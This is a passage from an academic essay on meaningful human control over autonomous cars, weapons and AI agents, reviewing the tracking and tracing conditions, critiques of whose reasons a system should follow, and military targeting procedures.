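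Under the full condition, a decision-making system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This requirement excludes a system that happens to respond well if nobody can show that it does. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which van den Hoven co-wrote, compares tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature but is unaffected by humidity. Mercury does this without understanding heat, and the machine likewise does not need a general capacity for moral understanding.

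The condition is demanding when applied to the commander's munition. If a school bus drives into the search area, she has a reason not to attack it, so the munition must hold its fire without her help. If her superiors call off the operation after launch, the munition cannot respond, because no signal can reach it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* counts responding to people's "changing instructions" as part of reason-tracking, and by that standard a weapon that nobody can contact always falls short to some degree. Under a more lenient reading, the munition could meet the condition by tracking reasons that people had built in beforehand, as long as those reasons were unlikely to change during the flight.

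### Huskies and wolves

A system can give right answers without tracking what it is meant to detect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the classifier learned to detect snow and would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to tell them from huskies in a great variety of surroundings, with or without snow.

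In the two philosophers' version, the classifier sorts new pictures without fail until someone tries this. In the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. It would score 100 per cent on any set of photographs in which only the wolves stand in snow, so a good score is weak evidence of tracking. Because the researchers produced the flaw on purpose, the case doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice.

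The experiment also suggests that watching what a system does can be a poor way to learn what it responds to, and so to verify tracking. Ribeiro and his co-authors showed the classifier's answers on ten photographs to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. When the researchers showed the same photographs with the parts that had determined each answer marked, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Still, more than a third of the students initially trusted the classifier after seeing both of the mistakes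 that pointed to snow.

Tracking also depends on what the people around a machine know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is in the tank. A crew that knows about the error can work out the true figure, so the gauge tracks the fuel for them, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. Because the gauge is the same in both cases, inspecting only the gauge could not settle whether the tracking condition holds.

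### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to control the car at the time. She is still responsible if she chose to drink earlier, knowing that she would drive and could cause a serious accident. Philosophers say that her responsibility traces back to that choice. Responsibility can also trace back to someone else, such as a person who secretly drugged her tea. There are doubts about how far this reasoning applies even to a single person, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven need it to cover accidents that involve several people and machines that act on their own.

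They approach such cases through the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system, although he can override it, and there are rules for when he should. In earlier work, van den Hoven argued that before entering such an environment, a pilot must check, or have someone check for him, that it will allow him to do what he ought to do. If the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he may still be responsible for the crash because he could have checked beforehand and did not.

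Van den Hoven calls this a meta-task responsibility, a duty concerning the conditions under which a person will carry out their other duties. It applies to anyone who helps to operate or deploy a system. But a pilot cannot inspect everything and has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed and the pilot was not at fault, that person may be responsible instead. Because users have a duty to check the system, designers have a duty not to make checking impossible or unreasonably hard. Designers who fail in this duty leave users in roughly the position of the students who looked at the husky photographs without explanations.

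The tracing condition itself adapts Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects and her role.

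The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders are. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they have had too little training. Together, they have all the required understanding, but no one person has all of it, so the system fails the tracing condition and there is a responsibility gap. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this can happen even when nobody intends to misuse the weapon.

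It is less clear how much understanding that person needs. "In a position to understand" suggests that a commander could meet the condition by having a good manual, even if she never opened it. But elsewhere the two authors write that a system may be out of control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duties, and that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A stricter reading, which requires actual understanding, fits their purpose better, because a manual can't help a commander prevent bad outcomes if she hasn't read it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt something close to this reading when they restate the condition as requiring a "proper moral and technical understanding". Neither reading requires anyone to know in detail how the system works internally. Someone who knew only that the classifier responds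 to snow would understand enough to avoid using it on huskies in winter.

### What the account relaxes

The definition of tracking applies "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" stand between a person and the effect. The reasons can be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers as well as the operator's, so long as they are human reasons and relevant to the case. A self-driving car should always follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but arguably not its owner's private interpretation of them. If the owner wants to go through a red light and the car stops, that counts in favour of human control. The two authors say that people must settle case by case whose reasons count. Later work arranges the candidates by how close their reasons are to the act, though this scheme has critics.

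Designers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may arguably remain under meaningful human control if planners give automated vehicles their own lanes. The car is no better at detecting cyclists, but it is now unlikely to meet one, and tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons only in situations it might realistically face.

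In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) therefore writes that people can have meaningful human control "even when they are not in operational control". The emergency brakes discussed earlier are an example, because they do what the driver has reason to want, and engineers who understand them designed them to do so.

Like its rivals, this account requires more than a person's presence for control. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientists who use machine learning, points out that a person can be in the loop without understanding or influencing the system. The man with the fire button fails the tracing condition because he doesn't know what the light means. Unless someone else in the chain has the understanding he lacks, nobody controls the weapon.

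Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions of control, but do not claim that the two together are sufficient. *Epistemic Control* goes further and defines control over scientific methods as meeting both. If the conditions are only necessary, a supporter of the direct requirement could accept both and add an operator as a third. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this addition on the separate ground that control in the morally relevant sense allows technology, distance and time to come between a person and the effects of her actions. The case of the drunk driver supports them on responsibility, since she is responsible for the crash because of a choice she made hours before. It is less helpful as an example of control, because nobody would say that she had the car under control when it crashed.

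### The verdict on autonomous weapons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied their conditions to weapons and largely agreed with the critics. They thought the robotic systems of 2018 could not track the reasoning that the law of war requires about necessity, proportionality and the distinction between civilians and combatants. They also thought these systems could not adjust to the many facts that matter on a disorderly battlefield, such as whether a civilian seems to have joined an armed resistance. A weapon that could start an attack there without human supervision would therefore not be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely here on critics such as Asaro and Noel Sharkey and report no tests of their own. Better machines could overturn their verdict, since it is a judgement about the technology of the time, but O'Connell's objection does not depend on how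 well the machines perform.

They were also doubtful about tracing. Roorda trusts NATO's targeting procedures because a commander who follows them will release a weapon only where it will act as she intends, and is clearly to blame if she releases it elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that no operator need be involved at the moment of attack. But they doubt that commanders would understand the weapons well enough just because a procedure told them to. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before each deployment:

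- how the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compare with those of human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be in the area
- whether it can comply with the law in that particular place
- whether the mission calls for closer human supervision
- whether her staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

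The account therefore allows a looser link between person and machine but sets a higher standard for the machine. A Reaper doesn't need to be able to tell a farmer from a fighter, because its pilot does that. A weapon without a pilot must respond correctly to everything a good pilot would have noticed and cared about, and someone must be able to show beforehand that it will. Since people are part of the system under assessment, putting a person back at the controls is one way to meet the tracking condition. In a crowded town, then, the account may in practice require an operator, just as the direct requirement does. But it treats the operator as a means of making the system responsive, so the operator is no longer needed once the machine responds well enough alone. The two authors suggest that this may already be true of some defensive systems, which could be both fully autonomous and under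 meaningful human control.

Whether a weapon is under meaningful human control also depends on who is using it, which is harder to accept. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that she satisfies both conditions, since the weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and to the facts she wants it to respond to. The same weapon would fail the tracking condition if its commander wanted to spare civilians. This makes sense if control is about responsibility, because the first commander is plainly guilty of a deliberate crime. It fits less well with the requirement that a system track the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, since one might expect the law to determine which reasons those are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system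 can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, so preventing harm requires other safeguards as well.

### How responsive is responsive enough?

No machine responds correctly every time, and the definition of tracking does not specify how reliably a system must respond to count as under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this and reply that people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose, taking into account which reasons matter, whose they are and what is at stake. A health care robot, for instance, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a shop robot. This is sensible, since a single threshold for weapons and shop assistants would be absurd. But, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge, it means that two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is under control, because they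 hold different views about which norms it should follow.

The theory they borrowed already had this gap. Fischer and Ravizza wrote that how much regularity to require of a person's responses is "a matter of judgment". Todd and Tognazzini show the problem with the example of Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he is incapable of seeing yours as a reason not to slap you. If his general pattern of recognition is good enough, the theory makes him responsible for slapping you, although he could not have recognised the reason against it. If the pattern is not good enough, he isn't responsible for slapping anyone else either, although he recognises why he shouldn't. Both results seem wrong. Todd and Tognazzini would also require that the person's mechanism be able to recognise the particular reason that is present.

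Machines can have blind spots of the same kind. Suppose a car gives way correctly to 98 of every 100 pedestrians, but the other two use wheelchairs and it never detects them. It would pass a 95 per cent threshold despite being completely unresponsive to the people it will hit. Todd and Tognazzini also considered a milder remedy, which assumes that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. They found this plausible for people, since a friend who sees why he should keep a promise to Jim can presumably see why he should keep one to Jill (though it would not help with someone blind to a whole type of reason). It is not plausible for machines, as the husky classifier showed when it recognised wolves in snow but missed them on grass. Designers would therefore have to set and test a separate threshold for each kind of situation that matters, rather than rely on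 an overall success rate.

Engineers have tried to make the theory more definite. Calvert describes a scoring method for automated driving that rates how far each person involved with the car can exert control over it. The scores would help in comparing two designs, but the method does not set an acceptable score. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers state explicitly the morally significant situations in which a system ought to operate, as well as those in which it technically can. A car's designers would then at least have to say whether it should drive on streets where there are people in wheelchairs. The theory still leaves the designers and their regulators to decide how many failures to tolerate there.

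## Whose reasons count when control is spread over many people

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave people to decide case by case whose reasons a system should follow. That is too little guidance for an engineer building a self-driving car, who has to know which reasons could bear on what the car does, who holds them and which should take priority if they conflict.

### A scale of reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons by how closely they influence what a system does, from proximal reasons near the act to distal ones further away. The idea comes from the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe observed in 1957 that someone can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. Intentions can therefore lie at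 different distances from action. Michael Bratman added that the more distant ones usually belong to plans, which people use to coordinate their actions over time and with one another. Joseph Raz counted rules and norms as reasons too, since they organise people's intentions much as plans do.

Suppose a car steers right. The driver's intention to leave the motorway explains this, but so do her intention to go home, her plan to get to bed early and her wish to do well at work the next day. The philosopher Donald Davidson called this the accordion effect, because an explanation of an act can stretch to include more of a person's reasons or shrink to include fewer and still be correct. Traffic law, a more distant reason, helps explain why the car leaves by the marked exit instead of cutting across the verge. That reason is the government's as well as the driver's.

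How proximal a reason is depends on both its timing and its complexity. A proximal reason, such as the intention to brake, is usually close to the act in time and too simple to divide into smaller reasons. Getting home safely is more complex because it consists of many turns, lane changes and speed adjustments, and it affects the car only through them. For timing, only the order of the reasons matters, not the length of the delay. If someone on Earth wants a vehicle on Mars to steer away from a crater, the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later, but her intention to steer is still the most proximal reason.

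People often have a distal reason without any of the proximal ones. A train passenger wants to reach the city by nine, but she has no intentions about when to brake and couldn't act on them if she did. Her reason can still explain the journey. The scale therefore suits a relaxed account, on which a person's reasons may govern a machine she never operates.

### From drivers to states

Traffic engineers already had a layered model of control, which John Michon published in 1985. It divides driving into strategic planning (where to go and by what route), tactical manoeuvring (such as overtaking or turning off) and operational control (steering, braking and accelerating). The higher levels constrain the lower ones. The strategic level corresponds roughly to distal intentions and the operational level to proximal ones, but the model covers only the driver's own tasks. The table lists the reasons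 in the example of the car that steers right, from most proximal to most distal.

| Reason for steering right | Who typically holds it | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|
| To turn the wheel to the right now | Driver | Operational |
| To leave the motorway at this exit | Driver | Tactical |
| To get home safely | Driver | Strategic |
| To have cars follow traffic law | Government | None |
| To keep people safe on the roads | Society | None |

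Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think Michon's model is too permissive as an account of control. Someone who only chose a destination would count as controlling a self-driving car, even if she did not understand how the car carried out her plan. The model also applies equally to people and machines, so the steering software would count as a controller. But software cannot be held accountable for an accident, so treating it like a human controller may leave nobody responsible.

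On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, anyone whose reasons the car follows is potentially a controller. The driver can control the destination, the maker's engineers can control how the car reacts when the driver stops paying attention, and a government can control the car's speed through traffic law. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also allow that a company, a society or a state can be a controller as a whole, but they do not discuss what it takes for a group to have a reason. A state's reasons are easier to identify than a company's because a state writes its traffic laws down. If a company's safety department wants its cars to stop whenever the situation is uncertain and its commercial department wants them to keep moving, the company's reason is unclear until someone settles the disagreement.

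### The car that obeyed its driver

A 2016 crash shows how a car can follow proximal reasons but not distal ones. A Tesla Model S was running on Autopilot, which steers and brakes in some conditions but requires the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. The car's sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, the driver did not brake, and he died in the collision. Tesla argued that the car had behaved as its limited capabilities allowed, and that the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

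If we consider only proximal reasons, the car was under the driver's control. It would have slowed if he had braked and returned to manual driving if he had touched the wheel. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car could not do this for him because it did not detect the lorry. It also could not detect that he was not going to intervene. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a better design would have slowed the car gradually after several unanswered warnings and stopped it in the emergency lane. They call the fault a control gap. The driver had stopped pursuing his general aim by his own actions, and the car was not built to achieve it reliably in his place.

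They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it makes the car respond better to their reasons. The crash only partly supports this, because an attentive driver could also have prevented it. But it does show that a working brake pedal is not enough to make a car do what its driver wants.

A car that responds to distal reasons also needs some way of choosing when reasons conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two rules as an illustration:

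1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that remain, respond to the most proximal.

They imagine Lucy, who dislikes automation and is driving herself home through thick fog. The car lets her drive until it detects a wreck in her lane, then takes over and swerves around it, because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on. John passes the same wreck with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and pushes the accelerator. His car disables the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue takes priority over his plan to go home.

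These two cases differ more than the rules suggest. Lucy would have swerved if she had seen the wreck, so the car does what she wants, whereas John knows the facts and wants something else. The two authors acknowledge that other policies might favour the driver's freedom, and do not recommend that cars force people to rescue others.

A more basic difficulty is that a more distal reason may not be more important. Lucy's career ambitions are more distal than her intention to brake for a dog, but they should not stop the car from braking. A law about animals on the road might make the car brake, but only because a still more distal reason happens to be a good one. The rules also don't rank equally distal reasons, as when one traffic law forbids crossing a solid line and another requires leaving room for a cyclist. The scale helps an engineer list the reasons and their holders, but she needs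 another way to rank them.

### Turning the idea into requirements

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the philosophical account into something that engineers could work with. They were thirteen researchers from engineering, computer science, design and philosophy, and they arrived at four properties by generating ideas together and grouping them:

- **A moral operating domain.** The system stays within the moral as well as the technical limits that its designers have stated.
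- **Compatible representations.** People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's abilities. This fails if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car treats the driver as in charge.
- **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- **Links between human decisions and machine actions.** People who make morally important decisions about the system know that they are responsible for them, and others can later work back from an outcome to those decisions.

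The third property, which draws on work by Frank Flemisch and others, is the most useful for judging an operator's position. A driver may have final authority over a car but be unable to exercise it, because she has lost track of the traffic or because the car alerts her at the last second. The same is true of a manager who approves an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the applicants. In both cases the remedy is to increase the person's ability or reduce her responsibility, since another override button would only add to her authority.

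Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient, even together. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. The researchers illustrate the properties with imagined cars and hiring systems, so their work shows how to apply them but not whether doing so prevents harm.

Steven Umbrello, a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, combines control through design with control through military operations. For the operational level he uses Merel Ekelhof's example of a pilot who attacks a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Before the flight, specialists supply the coordinates, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend satellite-guided bombs. The pilot cannot see the compound. He flies to the area from which a bomb can reach it, and the onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs. Umbrello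 concludes that the pilot has little meaningful control and that we should look for it in the organisation that planned the attack.

The design level concerns whether the weapon responds to the planners' reasons and whether someone understands it well enough to answer for it. Umbrello argues that each level depends on the other, because careful planning is of little use if the weapon does not behave as the planners expect, and engineers cannot build a suitable weapon without knowing what the planners need from it. He thinks that with both levels in place, even a fully autonomous weapon need not be a problem, because the plan limits what it can do.

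His example favours this conclusion, since planners can study a fixed building for weeks. Umbrello admits that weapons on the ground are harder to control in this way, because they may meet situations that the plan did not cover. A supporter of the direct requirement could add that even with the pilot in the cloud, no bomb falls unless he decides to drop it. He may know little about the target, but he can still turn back if someone radios him with news.

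### A driverless taxi

Calvert gives a more general map of the people who may control an autonomous system. The technology and its user are at the centre, with a remote supervisor at the edge of this inner group. The next layer contains the designers and manufacturers, those who train the user, and the system's surroundings. Governments, regulators and society are further out. Calvert also describes two ways control can improve. Users and machines learn from experience, which he calls implicit proximal updating, and people further away change the software, the training or the rules, which he calls explicit distal updating.

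Imagine a driverless taxi taking a passenger to a railway station. Firefighters have laid a hose across the road. The taxi stops and contacts an employee in a control room, who sees its camera feed and can approve a route but cannot steer. The hose is barely visible on her screen, and several other taxis are waiting for her. She approves the route straight ahead, and the taxi drives over the hose.

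On the map, the passenger is the taxi's user. She chose the destination and can see the hose, but she has no way to drive the taxi. The employee is the remote supervisor, who can affect the taxi's route but doesn't know about the hose. Both are close to the taxi on the map, but neither has both the knowledge and the power to act on it. The next layer includes the engineers who chose the cameras and decided when the taxi asks for help, and the trainers who taught the employee what to look for. The firefighters are part of the surroundings. They have the strongest reason to stop the taxi, but they can't unless the company has given them a way to do so.

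Designers can also use the map to decide where to look for remedies. Calvert asks them to check each person's knowledge and ability and to provide backups in case one part of the arrangement fails. The company could let passengers report obstacles, give each employee fewer taxis to handle or add a control that emergency workers can use. After the accident, the employee will probably recognise a hose next time, but only the engineers can change how the whole fleet behaves. If they don't, public complaints may lead a regulator to make them.

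But the map does not show whether the taxi should prioritize the passenger's train, the company's schedule or the firefighters. Calvert acknowledges that his framework captures tracking less easily than tracing, because people must still define and validate the relevant reasons for each system. He built the framework from published work and consulted six experts in choosing which related concepts to review. The framework can help designers find people they have overlooked, but they need a separate argument about whose reasons should count.

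### What a driver wants and what she has reason to do

Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher and one of the thirteen researchers who proposed the four properties, thinks accounts of this kind misdescribe what a system should track. In everyday speech, "her reason" can mean either a motivating reason or a normative one. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, which many philosophers identify with a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, whether or not the person knows about it.

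Veluwenkamp gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. Her belief and desire give her a motivating reason. If it isn't going to rain, she is wrong about the weather and has no normative reason to take the umbrella. She could also be right about the weather but fail to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella, which would be a mistake about reasons themselves.

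Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place intentions, plans, goals and norms on their scale. Veluwenkamp objects that these are not, strictly speaking, reasons, and that they can conflict with the reasons a person has. The ambiguity between the two remains wherever an item falls on the scale. A driver can be mistaken about a fairly proximal matter, such as whether this exit leads home, or a distal one, such as whether getting home early will help her career.

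The difference between motivating and normative reasons affects what engineers should build. Suppose a driver tells her car to take the next exit because she believes it leads home, but the bridge beyond it closed an hour ago. A car that tracks her motivating reasons takes the exit, while one that tracks her normative reasons stays on the motorway, or at least tells her about the bridge. Lucy's car tracked a normative reason when it swerved, because the wreck counted against driving straight on even though she had not seen it.

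Veluwenkamp argues that the reasons in the account must be normative, because those in the theory of responsibility behind it are. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain why people under hypnosis or in the grip of an addiction may not be responsible for what they do. An addict has motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will give her a high, but she can't respond to the good reasons she has for stopping. If tracking motivating reasons were enough for control, she would count as being in control of her drug use.

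According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the commander's weapon is under meaningful human control even in an unlawful attack. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails to track what it should, because it responds only to the commander's motivating reasons and not to the normative reasons against the attack, although the commander may still be responsible for using it.

His reading has a drawback that is hard to see in his umbrella example, because nobody minds being corrected about the weather. A car that tracks what its driver has reason to do may have to act against what she has decided, and someone must judge in advance when it should. The engineers can rely on a map if the judgement concerns a closed bridge, but they are making a moral judgement on John's behalf if it concerns whether he should give up his evening to help a stranger.

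### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Veluwenkamp's other criticism builds on this one. If a system should track normative reasons, it may be impossible to say whose reasons they are. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it refers essentially to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative. If I should visit her because it would create some happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and visiting someone else would be just as good if it created as much. According to traditional utilitarianism, everyone should maximise happiness, and all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

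His argument runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. According to its supporters, tracking plays an important part in this, because the people whose reasons a system tracks are the people who control it.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking them cannot pick out anyone in particular.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

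In the taxi case, the firefighters' need for water is a reason to keep off the hose. For a utilitarian, it is equally a reason for the passenger, the employee, the engineers and the regulator. On this view, a taxi that stopped for the hose would track a reason they all share, so its behaviour could not show which of them was in control. Even if utilitarianism is false, the argument shows that a theory meant to guide engineers and regulators depends on a disputed position in ethics.

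The premise about tracking has support in the texts. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying who holds which reasons makes it possible to determine who is or could be in control. But supporters could give it up, and this is one of three ways forward that Veluwenkamp describes:

- **Deny that all reasons are agent-neutral.** This saves the account, but at the price of rejecting many forms of consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs.
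- **Track motivating reasons after all.** Beliefs and desires always belong to someone, so tracking them can identify a person. But the account then loses the support of theories of individual responsibility, and needs a new justification.
- **Let tracing alone settle who is responsible.** Tracking would then show only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, whoever's they are.

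Veluwenkamp prefers the last of these, and it fits the original theory well, because tracing was already meant to find someone to answer for the system. In the taxi case, we would look for someone at the company who knew, or was in a position to know, that its cameras miss objects lying flat on the road, and we would not have to ask whose reason the hose was.

Baum and colleagues agree with Veluwenkamp that a system should track normative reasons, but they reply that a person's role can make such reasons her own. In their example, a research-group leader has an AI agent that answers her mail. She has a duty to keep unpublished work confidential as a member of her institution, and a duty to make time for students as their supervisor. Even if confidentiality ultimately rests on reasons that everyone shares, she includes it in her instructions to the agent because of her position. The agent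 therefore tracks her reasons, and she is responsible for what it does with them because of her roles.

This works well for someone who delegates her own tasks. Baum and colleagues accept that it limits the account to cases with such a person. Several people have roles in running the taxi, and the reasons of the pedestrians it passes matter too, though they have no such role. A utilitarian might also say that a role only assigns tasks, and that the reason for doing them is still the good that results.

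The reply also gives tracking a smaller role than it seems to. If the group leader's role makes her responsible for confidentiality, we can learn this from her contract before we know what her agent tracks. Her role identifies the responsible person, and tracking shows whether the agent did what that role required. This is close to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution, except that he would identify the responsible person by what she understands about the system, while Baum and colleagues start from her position.

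### If everyone shares control, does anyone have it?

Any account that allows many people to control a system faces an objection when those people want different things. The passenger wants to catch her train, the company wants its taxis to keep moving and the firefighters want the road clear. The taxi cannot satisfy them all. If they all control it, most of them do not get what they want, and it is hard to see in what sense they control it.

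The test for tracking partly answers this, because it depends on what the system would do if someone's reasons were different. Suppose a taxi stops at a red light and everyone on board wants it to. If it would still have stopped had the passenger wanted to keep going, it was tracking only the law. Disagreement therefore helps to reveal who has control. John controlled where his car was going until he reached the wreck, where the duty to rescue overrode his wishes. People can control different aspects of one journey, with the passenger choosing the destination and the city setting the speed limit, as long as someone has decided which reasons prevail when they conflict.

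Whoever makes that decision has a great deal of control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognise that people affected by a system may have conflicting moral reasons, and they want its designers to include those people when setting its moral limits. They also expect the limits to remain blurred, because people disagree. If a few engineers at the taxi company rank the reasons alone, they may have more control over what happens at the hose than the employee who approves the route, even though she is closer to the taxi on the scale.

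The objection is stronger if nobody has ranked the reasons. Suppose one team programs the taxi to keep delays short, another sets the minimum height at which an object counts as an obstacle, and the hose is slightly below that height. Together they have put the passenger's train ahead of the fire, though nobody decided to. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues discuss this as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes unclear who is responsible. They recommend that organisations record every relevant human decision. In this case, the records would include decisions about delays and obstacles, but none about fires.

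A compromise can have a similar result. If the designers gave some weight to everyone's wishes, the taxi might cross the hose at walking pace, so that the passenger missed her train and the firefighters lost their water anyway. The taxi's speed would vary a little with each party's reasons, and in that sense it would track them all, but no party would have any reason to want what it did.

The tracing condition offers some protection because it requires one person who understands what the whole system can do. Someone at the company who knew both teams' work might have noticed that the taxi would drive over hoses, and with enough authority she could have decided what it should do instead. If no such person exists, the taxi is not under meaningful human control, and the objection is correct about that company. A supporter of the direct requirement would want her in the control room, watching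 the road, but on a relaxed account she could have made the decision months earlier, provided that she could foresee the conflict and that the taxi would reliably do what she decided.

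## Control fixed before the system is released

Armed forces settle much of what happens in an attack long before anyone fires. Nathan Wood and others conclude that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before releasing it, even if nobody can contact it afterwards. In their view, people weigh the moral reasons when they plan, and the limits have to keep the weapon within what the planners decided. Unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Wood and the others don't require the weapon itself to respond to those reasons.

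### What is left for the pilot to decide

Umbrello took his example of the pilot in the cloud from Merel Ekelhof, who uses it to show how much planners decide. She describes the F-16 mission in *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog article that draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

The pilot goes through a standard cycle of six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess), but other people have already done most of the work. At the "fix" step he would normally identify the target, but here he relies on the aircraft's systems and the planners' checks. The "target" step covers the law and the risk to civilians, but intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already dealt with both, so he only has to load the coordinates. After the attack, others may have to assess what the bombs did.

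The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. Ekelhof sees arguments on both sides about whether pressing the release switch amounts to meaningful human control. It resembles pressing Article 36's fire button, but the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. She thinks it more useful to ask how the military organisation controls the critical decisions, which many people make at different times, an arrangement she calls distributed control. Some of those decisions do not involve a weapon, since staff may approve a target before anyone has considered how to attack it.

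According to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, a fighter pilot also exercises meaningful human control when he has seconds to decide, using only sensor data, whether to fire at an enemy beyond visual range. A person may therefore control an attack on a target he cannot see, but it does not follow that he can control an attack on a target nobody has chosen. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) raises concerns about attacks whose planners do not specify when and where force will be used. Instead, sensors and algorithms apply the planners' decision to whatever fits a stored profile. Ekelhof's planners, by contrast, specified the place and knew what was there.

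### The point of no return

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, extends the reasoning to weapons that find their targets after launch. He argues that the law of war requires a weapon's effects to be lawful, but does not require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. In his view, people can ensure lawful effects by using a weapon only where its limitations do no harm.

Under NATO's procedure, staff analyse the commander's goals, select and check targets, compare weapons, assign one, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results. They apply the law throughout. For example, if several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least, and they must reject any weapon they expect to cause excessive harm to civilians.

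All this planning leads up to what Roorda calls the central decision, the last point at which a person can influence the violence that follows. For a sniper, it comes when he pulls the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, before the platform has found any. The person who decides must consider five things:

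- the present situation
- how the weapon will behave
- how the situation may change before it strikes
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and her orders require

If she is not convinced that the effects will be acceptable, she should cancel the attack or keep planning. She could reduce the area or the time, narrow the types of target, gather more intelligence, set up a perimeter, warn civilians or choose another weapon.

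Roorda concludes that such weapons are never truly autonomous and that meaningful human control adds little to existing law. But his own account of NATO's procedure creates a difficulty for the tank-hunting platform. NATO distinguishes deliberate targeting, for specific targets that staff have already examined, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during an operation. Before attacking a dynamic target, staff must collect more data about it and obtain approval. The platform would collect the data with its sensors, but nobody would approve the particular target unless approving a type of vehicle in advance counts as approving every vehicle of that type. Whether it should count is disputed, and the procedure does not settle the question.

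### Limits on the weapon and its targets

In an article published online in November 2025, Wood turns this approach into a general account of control. He rejects the requirement of direct operation because he thinks it amounts to a ban, and he argues that people can limit what a weapon might do until its possible actions closely match what they intend.

Control can begin with the weapon's hardware. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. These limits hold even if the targeting software fails. A timer that deactivates the weapon after an hour is less secure because the timer may fail.

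People can also choose where and when a weapon is used. A weapon that cannot recognise some kinds of civilian vehicle may still be acceptable when those vehicles are absent. In a companion article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Wood argues that critics who say autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilian from military targets misunderstand the legal principle and overlook how armed forces deploy these weapons.

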